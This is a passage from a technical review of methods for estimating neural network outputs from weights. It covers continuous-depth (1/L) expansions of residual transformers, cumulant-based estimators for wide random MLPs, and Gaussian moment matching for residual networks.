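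The same experiment showed that the similarity comes from the gradients. Their strongest directions in neighbouring layers already had a cosine of about 0.95 before the first update, while the strongest directions of the random weights started at 0.04 and rose to 0.96 during training. Training therefore created the smoothness rather than preserving it, and Sander and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case.

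Neighbouring updates are weakly correlated in Liu and colleagues' Pythia measurements, which is further evidence against a small Δ. If each of the 22 middle layers of Pythia-410m moves the stream by 0.45 of its length, and successive moves are perpendicular, then multiplying the moves by 22 to express them as rates gives a Δ of about 14 stream lengths. Even in the most favourable case, with λ close to zero, the bound allows a gap of seven times the length of the stream. Nobody seems to have calculated the bound properly for a language model, but it would almost certainly be too large to use.

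One can build smoothness into a transformer instead. *Neural ODE Transformers* (2025) makes the weights a function of continuous layer time and reports performance comparable to GPT models. *Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks* (2026) converts a pretrained language model by treating each attention or perceptron branch as its own small differential equation, then trains the result for another 100,000 steps. This conversion does not require neighbouring layers to be similar. Both papers show that continuous models can work, but neither shows that an ordinary transformer is close to one.

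### Expanding in width instead of depth

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use ARC's method to solve a version of the given-network problem with a different small parameter. They apply it to wide, random plain networks with L hidden layers of width n. The method takes the weights of a particular network and averages only over its inputs, which physicists call a quenched average. Most theory of random networks concerns annealed averages, which are taken over the weights.

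The algorithm tracks the distribution of each layer's activity by its cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages and second-order cumulants are covariances. Higher-order cumulants are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure departures from one. A weight matrix W turns the averages μ into Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ into WΣWᵀ exactly, but the activation function requires an approximation. The second-order version treats each neuron's input as Gaussian and, under that assumption, calculates the average and variance of its output exactly. It approximates the covariance of two different neurons' outputs by multiplying the covariance of their inputs by the average slope of each neuron's activation function.

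For two ReLU neurons with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.1, this rule gives an output covariance of 0.0250, while the exact value is 0.0258. The error is roughly proportional to the square of the input covariance. In a wide random network, two neurons typically have a covariance of order 1/√n, so the error is of order 1/n.

At fixed depth, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of order 1/n^K. Wu and colleagues prove this for polynomial activation functions and observe it with ReLU. Cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once, such as variances, do not shrink with width, so the algorithm has to treat them more accurately. When K is odd, it also has to track one number that summarises the next order. Without these two adjustments, the error did not fall with width.

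Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs for a mean squared error of ε², and each run takes about n² operations, for a total of n²/ε². The best version of the algorithm needs only about n/ε², provided that ε² is at most of order 1/n². At width 256, it outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. The advantage was larger for rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the third-order version estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30%, while that many samples would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

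The method becomes less accurate with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its mean squared error grows like (L/n)^K, which roughly fits their experiments, whereas the error of sampling does not depend on depth. With eight hidden layers, the fourth-order version was already less accurate than sampling with the same compute. ARC has since launched a public contest for better methods. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, the contest's first phase uses networks with width 256 and 32 layers, compared with 8 layers in the warm-up. A residual stream might help, since random fluctuations do not build up with depth in a residual network whose branches are scaled by 1/√L, but Wu and colleagues' analysis covers only plain networks.

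### Weights that are not random

In *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, Kuang and Lin (2026) derive exact formulas for the mean and covariance of a residual layer's output when the weights are fixed and the input is Gaussian. They then replace the true distribution with a Gaussian after every layer. For smooth activation functions, their error bound holds for any fixed weights, trained or not. The small parameter is now the input variance. If it is proportional to a small number ε, the error is of order ε², while approximating the network by a linear function generally gives an error of order ε.

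For widely spread inputs, the error can be arbitrarily large. In Kuang and Lin's counterexample, a hidden neuron takes only the values 0 and 2, and the next neuron switches on only when that value exceeds 3, so the output is always zero. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance exceeds 3 with probability 2.3%. The method therefore predicts a positive average output, and the error grows in proportion to the output weight.

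Training can create structure of this kind, so a method for trained networks must identify which departures from a Gaussian matter. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests giving the algorithm "advice" that identifies them and updating this advice at every gradient step. Wu and colleagues also conjecture that an analysis of the weights can match any estimation method, including sampling, if it has access to the training history. Both ideas use more information than the final weights. Progress is difficult even for tiny networks. *AlgZoo*, ARC's collection of small trained models, says that matching sampling on a model with 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough.

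### What an estimator in 1/depth would need

An equivalent in 1/L would write the quantity of interest as

Q_L = Q_∞ + c/L + remainder

It would need a limit Q_∞ that one can compute from the weights, the coefficient c, and a bound on the remainder, all for less computation than sampling. For a single input and smoothly varying weights, these exist. If h(s) solves the ODE, the network's output is h(1) + δ(1)/L plus smaller terms, where δ follows the same kind of equation as the covariance correction for random networks:

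dδ/ds = f′δ − ½ d²h/ds², with δ(0) = 0

In the example with slowly falling weights, δ(1) is 1/2 and the remainder is 1/(6L²), which agrees with the exact result.

An average over inputs is harder, because solving the ODE separately for every input is no cheaper than running the network. We need equations for the averages themselves. If the stream were Gaussian at every layer time, with mean m and covariance S, these would be

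dm/ds = E[f(h, s)] and dS/ds = E[f′] S + S E[f′]ᵀ

A finite network also adds the covariance of each block's output, divided by L², which contributes to the 1/L correction. But the stream generally does not stay Gaussian. If f pushes positive coordinates up and negative ones down, a Gaussian splits into two clusters. Adding depth makes the steps finer but does not prevent the split, so the error of the Gaussian approximation does not shrink with depth. Controlling this error requires a second small parameter, such as 1/width or the spread of the inputs.

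A given linear network needs no expansion, since its average output equals its output for the average input. The table lists the existing results for other cases.

| Quantity to predict | Computable limit | Coefficient of 1/L | Bound on the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over random linear networks | Yes | Yes, before training and after one step | Yes, from exact formulas |
| Average over random nonlinear networks, untrained, infinite width | Yes | Yes, from an ODE | Yes, where the equations are smooth |
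| Typical trained network with two-layer blocks, fixed number of steps | In principle, by simulating a very large network | Not known | Only on the total error |
| One given network with smooth weights, one input | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the derivatives are bounded |
| One given random network with 1/√L branches | Not determined by the weights | No | No |
| One given trained transformer | None established | No | No |

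One can test whether a given transformer belongs with the smooth networks by removing every second middle layer and doubling the output of those that remain, which makes the steps twice as long. In a smooth network, this changes the 1/L term from c/L to 2c/L, so one can find c from the change in the final stream, much as one does for untrained networks by comparing two depths. Keeping only every fourth middle layer and multiplying its output by four should then change the final stream three times as much. If the layers instead make independent errors around a common average, the second change should be only √3 (about 1.7) times as large as the first.
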